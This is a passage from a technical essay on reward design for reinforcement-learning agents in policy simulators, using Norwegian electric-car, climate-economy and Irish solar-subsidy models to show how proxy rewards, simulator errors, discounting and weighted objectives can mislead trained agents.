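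These five outcomes make ten pairs. The share formula orders five pairs as the ministry does and five the other way round, so its coefficient is 0. The table gives the results for four formulas. Each outcome is scored by its final numbers of cars, and any outcome that breaches a cap or minimum counts as worse than every permitted one.

| Reward | All five outcomes | Without the heavy tax |
|---|---|---|
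| Electric share | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| Fewer petrol cars (−P) | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| Electric share, with petrol cars capped at 900,000 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Fewer petrol cars, with at least one million cars in total | 0.53 | 0.33 |

With all five outcomes, −P does poorly and the version with a minimum number of cars does best. If nobody thinks to include the heavy tax, −P appears to match the ministry's preferences almost perfectly. A high coefficient is therefore weak evidence about outcomes that nobody ranked, and a trained agent may well find some of these. Designers should deliberately include bad outcomes that would score well, alongside the ordinary scenarios that analysts usually compare.

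There is some evidence that the coefficient helps people choose rewards. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to pick rewards for a small test problem. Their success rate at picking rewards that trained good agents was 41% higher when they could see the coefficient as well as the formulas, and 82% preferred having it. The study was small, and its test problem was much simpler than a national car market.

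### Agents trained on rival rewards

Klu and colleagues did not compare rival rewards, but Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) did in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*. They used a simple model of the world's climate and economy with three state variables: the excess carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and a stock of knowledge about renewable energy. The agent can support renewables through taxes and subsidies, slow economic growth, do both or do neither. The researchers set an upper limit on carbon and a lower limit on output, then trained agents on two different rewards.

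One of these, the survival reward, gave the agent 1 point for each step within the limits and 0 otherwise. The other, the distance reward, grew with the distance from the limits. After enough training, agents with the distance reward always reached a green future, in which renewable knowledge and output kept growing. Agents with the survival reward sometimes reached it too, but in other runs settled into a fossil-fuel economy close to the limits, with no renewable knowledge left. From there, they could stay within the limits only by managing the economy constantly, and could no longer reach the green future.

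A designer could have predicted this risk from the survival formula. A fossil-fuel economy just inside the limits earns 1 point per step, the same as a green one, so the agent gets no extra reward for choosing the green one. Whether this is a failure depends on the policymaker's aim. If they only wanted to stay within the limits, the fossil-fuel economy does that, though with little margin for error.

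The lower limit on output also works much like the minimum number of cars in the earlier example. One of the agent's measures reduces emissions by slowing the economy, and without the limit, neither reward would penalise an agent for reducing output too far.

In *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?* (2023), Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues used the same model with three rewards and four learning algorithms. Their first reward grew with the distance from the limits. The second was the same, but was halved for any step that used one of the two measures and quartered for any step that used both. The third gave 1 point for reaching the green future, −1 for crossing a limit and 0 otherwise.

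The distance reward led agents to the green future most consistently. With the second reward, the agent did nothing as often as it could, as the formula suggests, but still intervened early in the run despite the penalty. Agents used the same mix of measures over the first 50 actions under all three rewards, which Wolf and colleagues took as a sign of a bottleneck in the model. When only one route leads to a good outcome, agents with quite different rewards may behave alike for a while, so a comparison of rewards has to cover the whole run.

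The learning algorithm also affected the strategies considerably, even with the same reward. Comparing different rewards in the Norwegian car model would therefore require several algorithms and repeated training with each. It would also require much longer training than the roughly 10,000 decisions in the original experiment. Wolf and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 steps in a model with only three state variables and four possible actions.

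## Checking that the simulator can tell the proxy from the aim

Training agents on rival rewards can expose a bad reward only if the simulator can produce outcomes that the rewards rank differently. A reward may match the real aim in every simulated run and still fail in the real country, because the modellers left out the factors that make the reward and the aim diverge. Designers can look for such omissions before training, mostly by reading the list of variables and running the model with hand-picked settings.

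### When the total number of cars is fixed

Suppose a model holds the total number of cars at N, so that E + P = N. The share formula then becomes:

f = 100 × (N − P) / N = 100 − 100P / N

With the total fixed at a million cars, the electric share rises by one percentage point for every 10,000 petrol cars that disappear. Rewarding the electric share, the number of electric cars or the fall in petrol cars therefore gives an agent the same incentives, apart from the scale of the reward. An experiment comparing the three would find no real difference, but this would not be evidence that the share is a good proxy, because the result follows from the fixed total, whatever real households do with their old cars.

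*Studying the Diffusion Effect of Policy Combinations on New Energy Vehicles* (2026), a study of the Chinese car market, makes this assumption openly. It simulates 1,000 consumers who choose between new energy vehicles and fuel vehicles, and 300 firms that choose which kind to make. It holds the total size of the market constant, so every new energy vehicle sold in China replaces a fuel vehicle. This keeps market growth from being mixed up with the effect of policy, which is sensible for a study of how policies shift the choice between the two kinds of vehicle.

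The learning agents in this study are the firms, not a government. Each firm uses Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of the expected return from each choice, and its reward is its profit relative to that of the firms it is linked to. Government policies, such as consumer subsidies and import tariffs on raw materials, are inputs that vary between scenarios.

The fixed total would become a problem if someone reused the model to train a government agent and rewarded it for a higher share of new energy vehicles. *The Dynamic Role of Subsidies in Promoting Global Electric Vehicle Sales* (2023) notes that electric cars cut emissions less when households buy them as second cars. With a fixed market, no policy could increase such purchases, so the agent's reward would look safer than it is.

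A good fit to past data would not reveal the problem either. The 2026 study tuned its learning algorithm to monthly market shares from March 2021 to September 2025. Market shares contain no information about market size, so a model could match them perfectly and still have the wrong total.

A total that changes over time can also cause this problem. In a 2018 doctoral thesis on electric cars in six countries, Gómez Vilchez projected each country's total car stock with statistical equations and linked those equations to a system dynamics model. If such a link runs only from the total to the market, the number of cars may grow every year but will be the same under every policy. The policy with the higher electric share in 2030 will then also have fewer other cars that year. The designer should therefore check whether the total differs between runs with different policies.

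The total number of cars is not constant in the Norwegian model used in SDGym. In the ten-year forecast by Orliuk and Yermolova, the number of electric cars rises while the number of petrol cars hardly falls. A designer would need to run the model at least twice, with different settings, to find out whether the total also responds to taxes and prices.

### Cars missing from the formula

Applied to Statistics Norway's count for the end of 2025, the share formula in SDGym gives:

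100 × 945,185 / (945,185 + 677,625) = 58.2%

The true electric share was 32.1%. The formula omits about 1.32 million diesel cars, hybrids and others, which made up 45% of the fleet.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what "petrol cars" means in the model. Orliuk and Yermolova do not define the term, but they use "ordinary", "conventional" and "petrol" cars interchangeably and never mention diesel, so they probably meant all cars that burn fuel. A designer could settle the question by comparing the model's starting value with the official counts for that year, because Norway has about three times as many cars that are not fully electric as petrol cars.

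If P covers only petrol cars, the formula creates some odd incentives. The table shows how the formula's value changes when 100,000 Norwegian drivers switch from one kind of car to another, starting from the fleet at the end of 2025.

| Switch by 100,000 drivers | Change in the formula (percentage points) | Change in the true electric share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol to electric | +6.2 | +3.4 |
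| Petrol to diesel | +3.8 | 0 |
| Diesel to electric | +2.4 | +3.4 |

The formula gives more credit for moving petrol drivers to diesel than for moving diesel drivers to electric cars. An agent cannot learn to move drivers to diesel in a simulator without diesel cars, where people who give up petrol cars must buy electric ones or have no car. But it may learn to tax petrol cars heavily, and in a real country that tax would lead some drivers to buy diesels.

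One solution is to model more kinds of car, as Gómez Vilchez did with nine powertrain technologies. An easier one is to define P as all cars that are not fully electric, provided that the model's fuel prices and running costs also suit this larger group.

### Actions that no government can take

Klu and colleagues let their agent control nine variables. The first two columns below come from their description, and the third is a judgement based on the variables' names.

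| Variable | Allowed values | Who mainly decides it |
|---|---|---|
| `vat` | 0.15, 0.3, 0.44 or 0.5 | Government |
| `gov_policy_on_taxes` | 0 to 1 | Government |
| `electricity_price` | 1 to 10 | Electricity market, with taxes and regulation |
| `oil_industry_capacity` | 1 to 2 million | Oil companies, under state licences |
| `average_car_lifetime` | 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 or 15 | Manufacturers and owners |
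| `price_ec_without_taxes` | 20,000 to 100,000 | Manufacturers |
| `price_pc_without_taxes` | 10,000 to 70,000 | Manufacturers |
| `km_per_one_battery` | 10 to 1,000 | Manufacturers |
| `kwh_per_battery` | 10 to 100 | Manufacturers |

A government directly sets only the first two. It can influence several of the others, for example by subsidising electric cars or paying owners to scrap old cars, but these measures cost money and may not work. An agent that can double the range of a battery directly avoids both the cost and the risk of failure.

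This can easily happen with a system dynamics model, because its constants include tax rates and assumptions about technology. SDGym lets an agent change any constant unless the user restricts the list. Klu and colleagues chose variables that affect the numbers of electric and petrol cars, and set ranges to test the library's features. A ministry would instead need to start with the measures it can legally take.

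The lifetime of cars shows how much difference this can make. The agent can set it to at most 15 years, whereas the average age of scrapped private cars in Norway was between 18.1 and 19.2 years in every year from 2007 to 2025. Modellers commonly calculate the number of cars scrapped each year by dividing the stock by the average lifetime. In such a model, an agent could set the lifetime to one year while most cars run on petrol, which would remove about two-thirds of them within a year. Once most cars were electric, it could raise the lifetime to 15 years to keep them on the road. It could make both changes within months, because it acts every 1.2 months.

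The list also lacks some real options. None of the four values for VAT is 25%, Norway's standard rate, so the agent cannot reproduce that part of existing policy for comparison. *Analysis and testing of electric car incentive scenarios* (2019), which modelled the Dutch and Norwegian markets, concluded that a transition away from fossil-fuel cars requires emission targets for manufacturers. The table has no variable for such targets.

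Letting an agent change technology or behaviour can still help answer a different question, namely what would have to be true for a target to be met. Microsoft's *Carbon Neutrality* describes RL-GCAM, which uses reinforcement learning to adjust technical and behavioural factors in a global integrated assessment model, which combines the economy, energy use and the climate. RL-GCAM searches for combinations of these factors that lead to a chosen share of electric vehicles in China. A government would still need to find policies that could bring about those conditions, and to check that reaching the share would cut emissions.

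### Impossible values and allowed ranges

An agent can also raise its reward by exploiting errors in the simulator. Suppose the simulator removes petrol cars in steps of 0.1 years, and L is the average lifetime in years:

P(next) = P × (1 − 0.1 / L)

With a lifetime of one year, each step removes 10% of the cars. With a lifetime of 0.05 years, a single step removes twice as many cars as there are, so 900,000 petrol cars become −900,000.

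Klu and colleagues tested two simulation libraries and found that one, BPTK-Py, had no support for keeping stocks from falling below zero. They considered this harmless in their model because stocks became negative only when they entered invalid inputs. The allowed input ranges are therefore an important safeguard, which a user could remove by widening them.

Such an error would earn a high reward under the share formula. With 500,000 electric cars and −100,000 petrol cars, the electric share is 125%. An analyst would notice the error, but the agent would learn to repeat the actions that led to it. Replacing negative numbers with zero would not solve this, because the share would still be 100%, the best possible score. It is safer to stop the run, give no reward for it and correct the model.

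Two settings can also be impossible in combination even if each is possible alone. The agent in SDGym may choose a range of 1,000 kilometres and a battery of 10 kilowatt-hours, so the car would use one kilowatt-hour per 100 kilometres. Real electric cars typically use 15 or more. If the model calculates running costs from these variables, driving an electric car becomes almost free.

A second simulation library would not catch this. Klu and colleagues ran the Norwegian model in both libraries and got the same results, which suggests that the software solved the equations correctly but is not evidence that the equations describe Norway accurately.

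Even when all values are possible, their limits can determine the result. If the reward keeps rising as petrol cars become more expensive, the agent will choose the highest price available, so a designer who set the maximum at 70,000 has effectively chosen the policy. Grants and tariffs reached their limits this way in the solar panel study, which simulated policy in Ireland. A strategy at a limit can be right if the limit is real, such as a legal maximum or a fixed budget. If the limit is only a guess, the designer should raise it and retrain the agent to see whether the strategy moves to the new limit.

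Agents may also reach the limits often during training. SDGym rescales every action to run from −1 to 1, and Klu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.7. This noise would push an action in the middle of its range past a limit about 15% of the time. With nine such actions, at least one would pass a limit in almost four out of five steps. The model therefore has to produce sensible results at the limits, even if the final strategy stays away from them.

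### Changing the model's assumptions

Modellers usually test a simulator against history. Orliuk and Yermolova compared their model with past numbers of electric and petrol cars and found a close match. This is useful, but an agent may try taxes far outside the historical record. *Analysis and testing of electric car incentive scenarios* checked whether its model reproduced sales from 2010 to 2017, and also how it responded when the modellers changed policy or switched off individual feedback loops.

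Assumptions about how people decide can affect a simulator's results as much as the policies do. The 2026 study of China replaced its learning firms with firms that imitate their neighbours, and new energy vehicles then spread much faster than they did in reality. The version with learning firms fitted reality better, though the researchers had tuned three of its settings to market data. A government agent trained with the imitating firms might learn that small subsidies are enough.

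For the Norwegian fleet, an important assumption is how many other cars disappear for each electric car added. The household data from Camara and colleagues imply about 0.57, while a fixed fleet size implies 1. The table shows the effect of adding 100,000 electric cars to the fleet at the end of 2025, counting diesels and hybrids among the other cars.

| Other cars removed per electric car added | Fall in other cars | Electric share afterwards |
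|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 35.5% |
| 0.57 | 57,000 | 35.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 34.3% |

Between the first row and the second, the number of cars removed falls by 43%, but the electric share falls by only half a percentage point. An agent rewarded for the share would receive almost the same reward in either case. The designer should therefore rerun the model with several replacement rates and check both the reward and the number of other cars.

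### A checklist before training

1. Write down what each variable in the reward represents, and compare its starting value with official figures for the same year.
2. Remove any action that the government cannot take, and limit how often the agent can change the rest.
3. Run the model with every combination of the lowest and highest setting for each action. With nine actions, this takes 512 runs.
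4. Look for negative stocks, shares above 100% and physically impossible combinations in these runs.
5. Check whether the total number of cars, or whatever total the reward depends on, differs between policies.
6. Rank the runs by the proxy reward and by the best available measure of the real aim. If the two rankings are identical, find out whether an assumption in the model forces them to agree.
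7. Repeat some runs with a time step half as long. If the results change much, the cause is probably a calculation error.
8. Change the most doubtful assumptions one at a time, then several together, and repeat the ranking. If the proxy and the aim agree only under one set of assumptions, collect better evidence for those assumptions or choose another reward.

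## Rewarding levels, changes or end results

After choosing a measure and checking the simulator, a designer still has to decide when the agent is rewarded for it. The electric share of all cars, for instance, can be turned into at least four different rewards:

- With a level reward, the agent receives the current share at every step.
- With a change-based reward, it receives the rise or fall in the share since the last step, as in SDGym's Norwegian experiment.
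- With a yes/no reward, it receives 1 for any rise, however small, and 0 otherwise.
- With an end reward, it receives the final share at the last step and nothing before that.

The table shows the undiscounted totals for five invented runs. Each run starts with a share of 20% and lasts ten years, with one step a year.

| Electric share over ten years | Level | Change | Yes/no | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
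| Jumps to 30% in year 1 and stays there | 300 | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| Stays at 20%, then jumps to 30% in year 10 | 210 | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| Rises by one point a year to 30% | 255 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Jumps to 40% in year 1, falls back to 20% in year 10 | 380 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Drops to 11% in year 1, then rises by one point a year to 20% | 155 | 0 | 9 | 20 |

The level reward is highest for the temporary jump to 40%, even though the share ends where it started. The yes/no reward gives the run that collapses to 11% nine times as much as the run that jumps to 30% and stays there. The change-based and end rewards rank the five runs in the same order.

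### Why the path drops out of a sum of changes

Let Mₜ be the value of the measure after step t. Over a run of n steps, the undiscounted changes add up to:

(M₁ − M₀) + (M₂ − M₁) + … + (Mₙ − Mₙ₋₁) = Mₙ − M₀

In the sum of the changes, every value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel. The agent cannot affect the starting value M₀, so maximising the sum is the same as maximising the final value.

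A reward for the fall in petrol cars is a poor fit for a climate aim because it ignores when the fall happens. Suppose the number of petrol cars falls from 1,000,000 to 500,000 after year 1 in one country and after year 9 in another. Both countries get 500,000 points. But over ten years, the yearly numbers of petrol cars in use add up to 5.5 million in the first country and 9.5 million in the second. At 800 litres per car per year, the second country burns an extra 3.2 billion litres of fuel. A level reward of −P, where P is the number of petrol cars in use each year, captures this difference because it adds up over the years, as emissions do.

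Change-based rewards suit aims that concern the final result. In SCML, a simulator of companies trading in a supply chain, the default reward is the change in the agent's balance after each action, so the rewards add up to its profit over the run. How the balance moves during the run matters little to a trader, as long as the company does not run out of money.

### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ below 1, the values no longer cancel completely. The return becomes:

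G = γⁿ⁻¹Mₙ − M₀ + (1 − γ)(M₁ + γM₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²Mₙ₋₁)

The last part is a small level reward. At each intermediate step, the agent receives a fraction 1 − γ of the current value, so it gains by raising the measure early. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and ten steps a year, a fall in petrol cars after year 9 comes 80 steps later than one after year 1, so it is worth 45% as much (0.99⁸⁰).

The discount therefore rewards the country that acts early more, but not by enough. Compared with keeping a million petrol cars for all ten years, early action avoids 4.5 million petrol-car-years and late action avoids 0.5 million, a ratio of nine to one. An annual discount factor of about 0.76 would reproduce that ratio, but only for these two dates, and it would shrink every other delayed reward. If early cuts matter because emissions accumulate, it is simpler to reward the agent each year for keeping that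 year's emissions low.

Researchers often choose the discount factor to help the agent learn. Strnad and colleagues tuned it along with other training settings and used 0.96. They also pointed out that two established climate-economy models reach very different results mainly because they use different discount rates, and argued that simple rewards based on limits can be easier to justify. But their own climate-economy model takes one step a year, so a factor of 0.96 is itself a discount rate of about 4% a year. A government that disagreed with that rate would also have reason to disagree with the agent's strategy.

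### How many steps there are in a run

The discount applies once per step, so it matters that Klu and colleagues report 1,000 steps for a run that should have 100. An error in the number of steps, the length of a step or the length of the run could explain the mismatch, and the consequences differ widely at a discount factor of 0.99:

| Possible run | Weight of a reward one year later | Weight of the last reward |
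|---|---|---|
| 100 steps of 0.1 years (10 years) | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 steps of 0.01 years (10 years) | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 1,000 steps of 0.1 years (100 years) | 0.90 | 0.00004 |

In a 100-step run, the return puts 37% of its weight on the final electric share and 63% on the shares at earlier steps. In a 1,000-step run, the final share has almost no weight, and half the weight falls on the first 69 steps. If each step lasts 0.01 years, the agent is mainly rewarded for what happens in the first eight months.

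A run of 100 steps seems most likely. The code of WhyNot, a similar library, ends a run when the simulated time reaches a set end time, which would give 100 steps here. SDGym also lets the simulator and the agent use different time steps, so the 1,000 steps may be the simulator's rather than the agent's. Papers could avoid this ambiguity by stating the discount per simulated year.

Halving the length of a step also roughly doubles the undiscounted total of a level reward, because the reward is given twice as often, whereas a sum of changes stays the same. If the formula also includes a one-off penalty, for example for exceeding a carbon limit, that penalty then counts for half as much relative to the rest. A robotics library from mujocolab avoids this by multiplying each reward by the length of the step, so that a task has the same expected total at 50 steps per second as at 200. This scaling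 is wrong for a change-based reward, because the changes already get smaller as the steps get shorter.

### Rewarding any rise

SDGym also offers the yes/no reward, which Klu and colleagues describe as a way to make the agent's signal more regular. This reward limits the damage from extreme values. If a simulator error produces an electric share of 125%, the agent gets 1 point for the jump, the same as for any other rise.

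But the yes/no reward ignores the size of each change, so rises and falls no longer cancel. If the share drops from 20% to 11% in one step and then climbs back one percentage point per step, the agent earns nine rewards in ten steps for no overall gain. Subtracting one reward for each fall only lowers the total to eight. Capping each change at one percentage point has the same flaw, because the nine-point drop then counts as a one-point drop.

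An agent that can raise the share at every step doesn't need such a drop. It can earn the maximum of 100 points in a 100-step run by raising the share by 0.01 percentage points each time, for a total rise of one percentage point. Faster progress earns nothing extra and may leave less room for later rises, so the agent has a reason to raise the share slowly. The sudden drop becomes attractive when the share is near its ceiling, as the electric share of new sales in Norway now is.

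The agent also receives rewards for random fluctuations. If a measure moves up or down at random with no trend, it rises in about half of all steps, so the agent gets about half the maximum reward without achieving anything.

A yes/no reward for staying within a limit does not have these problems. With the survival reward used by Strnad and colleagues, for instance, an agent gains nothing by crossing a limit and coming back.

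### Potential-based shaping

Changes in a measure can also guide an agent towards a distant goal without altering the goal. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed when this works. The designer keeps the original reward and adds a bonus at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. The potential function Φ gives each state a number, such as the electric share or the distance from a carbon limit. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a bonus of this form never changes which strategies are optimal, and that any other kind of bonus based on the state and action can change which are optimal in some environments.

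This is again because the terms cancel. Over a run, the discounted bonuses add up to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), so the agent can't collect more by revisiting states. The agent can't influence the first state, and in a run that never ends, discounting shrinks the last state's term to zero if the potential is bounded. In a run that ends, the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end, or the bonus will favour some final states over others.

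The guarantee applies only to optimal strategies. An agent that is still learning may behave quite differently with the bonus, which is why designers add it. The bonus also does not correct a flawed original reward, since the agent still ends up pursuing the same flawed goal.

A change-based reward looks much like this bonus, with the measure as the potential, but it is the agent's entire reward. It gives the agent a goal only because the agent keeps the final value. If the designer set the potential to zero at the end, the last step would take back everything the agent had earned, and all strategies would be equally good.

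With discounting, the two also differ because the shaping formula multiplies the new value by γ and SDGym's change-based reward does not. The gap is (1 − γ)Mₜ at each step, which produces the small level reward in the earlier formula. A designer who wants to add changes as a guide without altering which policies are optimal must include the γ.

### What happens after the last step

An agent has no incentive to improve anything that happens after its run ends. In the petrol car example, early action avoids nine times as many petrol-car-years as late action over ten years, but only 1.7 times as many over twenty years (9.5 million compared with 5.5 million). A ten-year level reward therefore undervalues late action. If the reward also includes costs, the agent may stop paying people to scrap old cars in the last few years of the run, because most of the benefit would come after it ends.

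End rewards and undiscounted changes have a different weakness, which is that the agent can focus on the final count. It could create a rush of registrations just before the end of its run, like the one in Norway before the VAT rules changed, and the later fall in sales would not affect its score.

Designers can reduce both problems by simulating more years than the policy covers, or by adding an estimate of later benefits and harms to the last reward. But longer runs are harder to learn from. Strnad and colleagues saw this in a second, more complex model with seven state variables, including population and several stores of carbon. Successful runs often settled after about 100 years, but some that seemed settled crossed a limit much later, so the researchers simulated up to 500 years.

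At first, the agent in this model often did nothing between years 20 and 60. This kept it within the limits for a while, but it crossed the carbon limit some time after year 100. It learned to act early only after many more runs. The discount factor of 0.96 may have made early action harder to learn, because with one step a year, a reward 100 years away has less than 2% of the weight of an immediate one.

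The agent's success rate fell again with further training. Strnad and colleagues suggest that the agent's stored experience had filled up with examples from later years, leaving too few from the early decades when its decisions mattered most.

### Three rewards in a climate-economy model

The best evidence on how these choices affect trained agents comes from AYS, the simpler model that Strnad and colleagues used. Wolf's master's thesis, *Climate Change Policy Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes the experiments with three rewards more fully than the later publication by Wolf and colleagues. The agents acted once a year, with a discount factor of 0.99.

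The distance reward is a level reward. Wolf rescaled excess carbon (A), economic output (Y) and renewable knowledge (S) to run from 0 to 1 and used the squared distance from the point where the two limits meet and renewable knowledge is zero:

r = (A − 0.59)² + (Y − 0.37)² + S²

The cost reward reduces this whenever the agent slows growth or supports renewables. The sparse reward is close to an end reward, because it gives points only for reaching the green future or crossing a limit.

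Runs end when the agent crosses a limit or comes close to either the green future or a stagnant fossil-fuel economy. Wolf roughly estimates that the distance reward gives about 2 points for a year near the green future, so an agent that stayed just short of it for another century could collect about 200 more points before discounting. To prevent this, Wolf followed Strnad and colleagues in giving the agent an estimate of the remaining discounted rewards when it reaches either end state.

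A negative level reward, such as −P, reverses the incentive. In the petrol car example, a ten-year run with early action scores −5.5 million points, while a run that breaks down after one year scores −1 million. The agent may therefore learn to cause a breakdown unless the designer adds a large enough penalty for it.

Even with the extra reward, agents trained on the distance reward kept slowing economic growth after they had built up enough renewable knowledge, which delayed their arrival at the green future. Wolf thought they were trying to collect more reward by staying in the run longer, and noted that slower growth also kept them further from the carbon limit. With the cost reward, agents that learned successfully stopped intervening at this stage and let the economy drift to the green future. The main DQN agents did much the same with the sparse reward. The distance formula, which does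 not penalize the use of either measure, therefore probably caused the continued slowing of growth, and a government should not treat it as policy advice.

The rewards also affected how often agents succeeded. The table shows the percentage of training runs that reached the green future:

| Learning algorithm | Distance reward | Cost reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 59% | 49% | 43% |
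| DQN with several refinements | 65% | 57% | 24% |
| A2C | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO | 60% | 0% | 2% |

These figures include runs from early in training, so they reflect how quickly an agent learned as well as how good it became. Each is an average of only three repetitions. Wolf also did not retune the algorithms' settings for the sparse reward, which may partly explain that reward's poor results. Probably no reward could have achieved a 100% success rate, because from some starting points with high carbon and high output, every agent Wolf tested crossed the carbon limit.

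PPO fell from 60% to 0% with the cost reward, the most striking result. Doing nothing in a given year earns the full distance reward, while using both measures earns only a quarter of it. But Wolf and colleagues found that successful agents mostly used both measures for the first 23 years. PPO and A2C learned to do nothing, according to Wolf because they did not explore enough to discover that giving up reward early earns more later. Both DQN versions, which reuse stored experience, did discover this. The cost reward therefore made good strategies harder to find, even though they still earned more over a whole run.

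The sparse reward has a similar trap. An agent that acts at random usually crosses a limit, so at first it mostly receives −1. The stagnant fossil-fuel economy earns 0, which is better, and Wolf found that A2C and PPO tended to end up there with this reward. Potential-based shaping might help. It would supplement the sparse reward with a term based on changes in the distance from the limits, in the form that leaves the optimal strategies unchanged. Wolf did not test this combination.

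## Combining several aims in one reward

Most policies have more than one aim. A ministry that subsidises solar panels wants people to install them, but it also wants to limit its spending and avoid changing the rules every year. A reward is a single number, so the designer has to decide how much of one aim the agent may give up for another. They can weight the aims and add them, multiply them, set limits on some of them or rank them in strict order. They can also train several agents and let people choose among the results.

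### A weighted sum: solar panels on Irish dairy farms

In *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Solar PV Policy Design under Uncertainty*, Faiud and colleagues used a weighted sum to search for ways to persuade Irish dairy farms to install solar panels. Each year from 2025 to 2040, their agent sets a grant of up to 60%, the interest rate on a subsidised loan (0 to 8%) and a feed-in tariff, the price farms receive for electricity they send to the grid. The simulator divides the farms into groups, calculates how attractive solar panels are to each group, and converts this into a probability of installing them that year.

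The reward for each year is:

R = w₁A − w₂C − w₃D

A is the number of new adopters and C is the public cost, both rescaled. D is the average change in the three settings since the previous year, with each change measured as a fraction of that setting's allowed range. If the agent raises the grant from 0 to 30%, half its range, and leaves the other two settings unchanged, D is one-sixth.

The last term discourages reversals but not sudden jumps. Raising the grant from 0 to 60% in one year incurs the same total penalty, before discounting, as raising it by ten points a year for six years. In one of the strategies the agents learned, the grant rose sharply after the first few years. Squaring the changes before adding them up would make the penalty for the single jump six times that for the gradual rise.

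Faiud and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) and several values of the cost weight w₂. Each agent trained for a million simulated years, and the researchers repeated the training five times. They then tested the strategies on 300 new runs and picked out three as low-cost, balanced and high-adoption:

| Cost weight | Algorithm | Adopters | Public cost | Average cost per adopter |
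|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | PPO | 2,682 | €7.27 million | €2,700 |
| 1.6 | PPO | 3,495 | €22.47 million | €6,400 |
| 0.5 | TD3 | 4,145 | €41.73 million | €10,100 |

The averages understate the cost of each additional adopter. Moving from the first strategy to the second adds 813 adopters for €15.20 million, or about €18,700 each. Moving from the second to the third adds 650 for €19.26 million, or about €29,600 each. The €2,700 average for the cheapest strategy is also hard to interpret, because the study reports no run without subsidies and some of the 2,682 farms might have installed panels anyway.

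The study also tested three fixed levels of support. Based on the percentages it reports, the most generous level attracted about 3,500 adopters for about €25 million. The balanced strategy attracted almost as many for roughly 10% less money, so adjusting the subsidies over time helped modestly.

The reward counts adopters, not electricity or emissions. A farm with a few panels counts as much as one that covers every shed roof, so the agent earns no more for the larger installation. If the ministry's aim is to cut emissions, the first term should measure the emissions that the panels avoid.

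### The price hidden in the weights

In a weighted sum, the weights and units together determine how much of one aim the agent will give up for another. Suppose a designer counts adopters in units of 500 and costs in units of €5 million, and gives both a weight of 1. One more adopter adds 1/500 to the reward, and one more euro subtracts 1/5,000,000, so the agent will spend up to €10,000 for an extra adopter. If a colleague later measures costs in units of €10 million and leaves the weights alone, the agent will spend up to €20,000. Rescaling a term therefore changes its effective weight, even if the weight written in the paper or code stays the same.

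Faiud and colleagues do not report their units or the other two weights, so a reader can't convert a cost weight of 1.6 directly into euros, but their results allow a rough estimate. The agent with a cost weight of 1.6 paid €18,700 each for the extra 813 adopters, while the agent with a weight of 2.0 did not. The most an agent will pay per extra adopter is inversely proportional to its cost weight, so the first agent's limit is 25% higher than the second's and must lie between €18,700 and about €23,400. A cost weight of 0.5 then implies a limit of roughly €60,000 to €75,000.

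This calculation assumes that the agents found the best strategies for their rewards, and that discounting and the penalty for policy changes made little difference. The price is approximate, but it is still more useful to an official than the weight, since many would object to spending €60,000 to get solar panels onto one more farm.

Small changes in weights can also have large effects. Reducing the cost weight from 2.0 to 1.6 tripled public spending. If a designer reports results for only one set of weights, slightly different weights might have produced a very different policy.

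### Compromises that no weights can reach

A plan is efficient if no other available plan is better on one aim without being worse on another. One might expect that every efficient plan would come out best under some set of weights, but this is not always true. The table shows three invented transport plans, scored from 0 to 10 on two aims:

| Plan | Clean air | Affordability | Sum | Product | Lower score |
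|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 2 |

All three plans are efficient. With equal weights, A and C tie for first. A wins if clean air gets slightly more weight, and C wins if affordability does. No weights make B the best plan, even though many ministers would choose it. An agent trained on a weighted sum would jump from one extreme to the other as the designer adjusted the weights.

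Xiong and Tambe (2025) present *VORTEX*, a method for adding people's preferences to an existing reward, and state that a strategy is efficient if and only if it is the best under some weighting. This is true only if the efficient options form a curve that bulges outwards, with no dents like the one at B. Randomising can fill in such dents. An agent that tosses a coin between A and C averages 6 on both aims, which beats B. But a country that goes through the policy only once gets either dirty air or unaffordable transport, not the average.

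### Multiplying aims: the AI Economist

Multiplying the scores in the table ranks B first, because a low score on either aim lowers the whole product. The best-known use of a product in a policy simulator is the tax planner in *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020). Four simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade and build houses, while the planner sets income tax rates ten times per run and shares the revenue equally among them. The planner's reward is the change in the product of equality and productivity.

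Productivity is the total number of coins the workers own. Equality is based on the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that uses the gaps between every pair of people:

equality = 1 − Gini × N / (N − 1)

N is the number of workers. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything.

This product turns out to be a weighted sum in disguise. Let x₁ be the coins of the poorest of the four workers and x₄ those of the richest. Multiplying out the definitions gives:

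equality × productivity = 2x₁ + 1.33x₂ + 0.67x₃ + 0x₄

When the reward is equality times productivity and there are four workers, an extra coin for the poorest raises the reward three times as much as one for the second richest, and an extra coin for the richest adds nothing. If the workers own 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the reward is 66.7. It is also 66.7 if each owns 16.7 coins. The planner is therefore indifferent between the two outcomes, even though the second has a third less output and leaves three of the four workers poorer. People would disagree about whether to accept that exchange, but few would notice that "equality times productivity" implies it.

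Products have a practical advantage over sums because the choice of units doesn't affect the ranking. Counting coins in hundreds, for example, changes every product by the same factor. The choice of zero point does matter. If affordability in the transport example ran from 10 to 20 instead of 0 to 10, the products would be 120, 75 and 40, and A would win instead of B. Products therefore suit measures with a natural zero, such as income. They are unsafe for measures that can turn negative, because two negative scores give a positive product.

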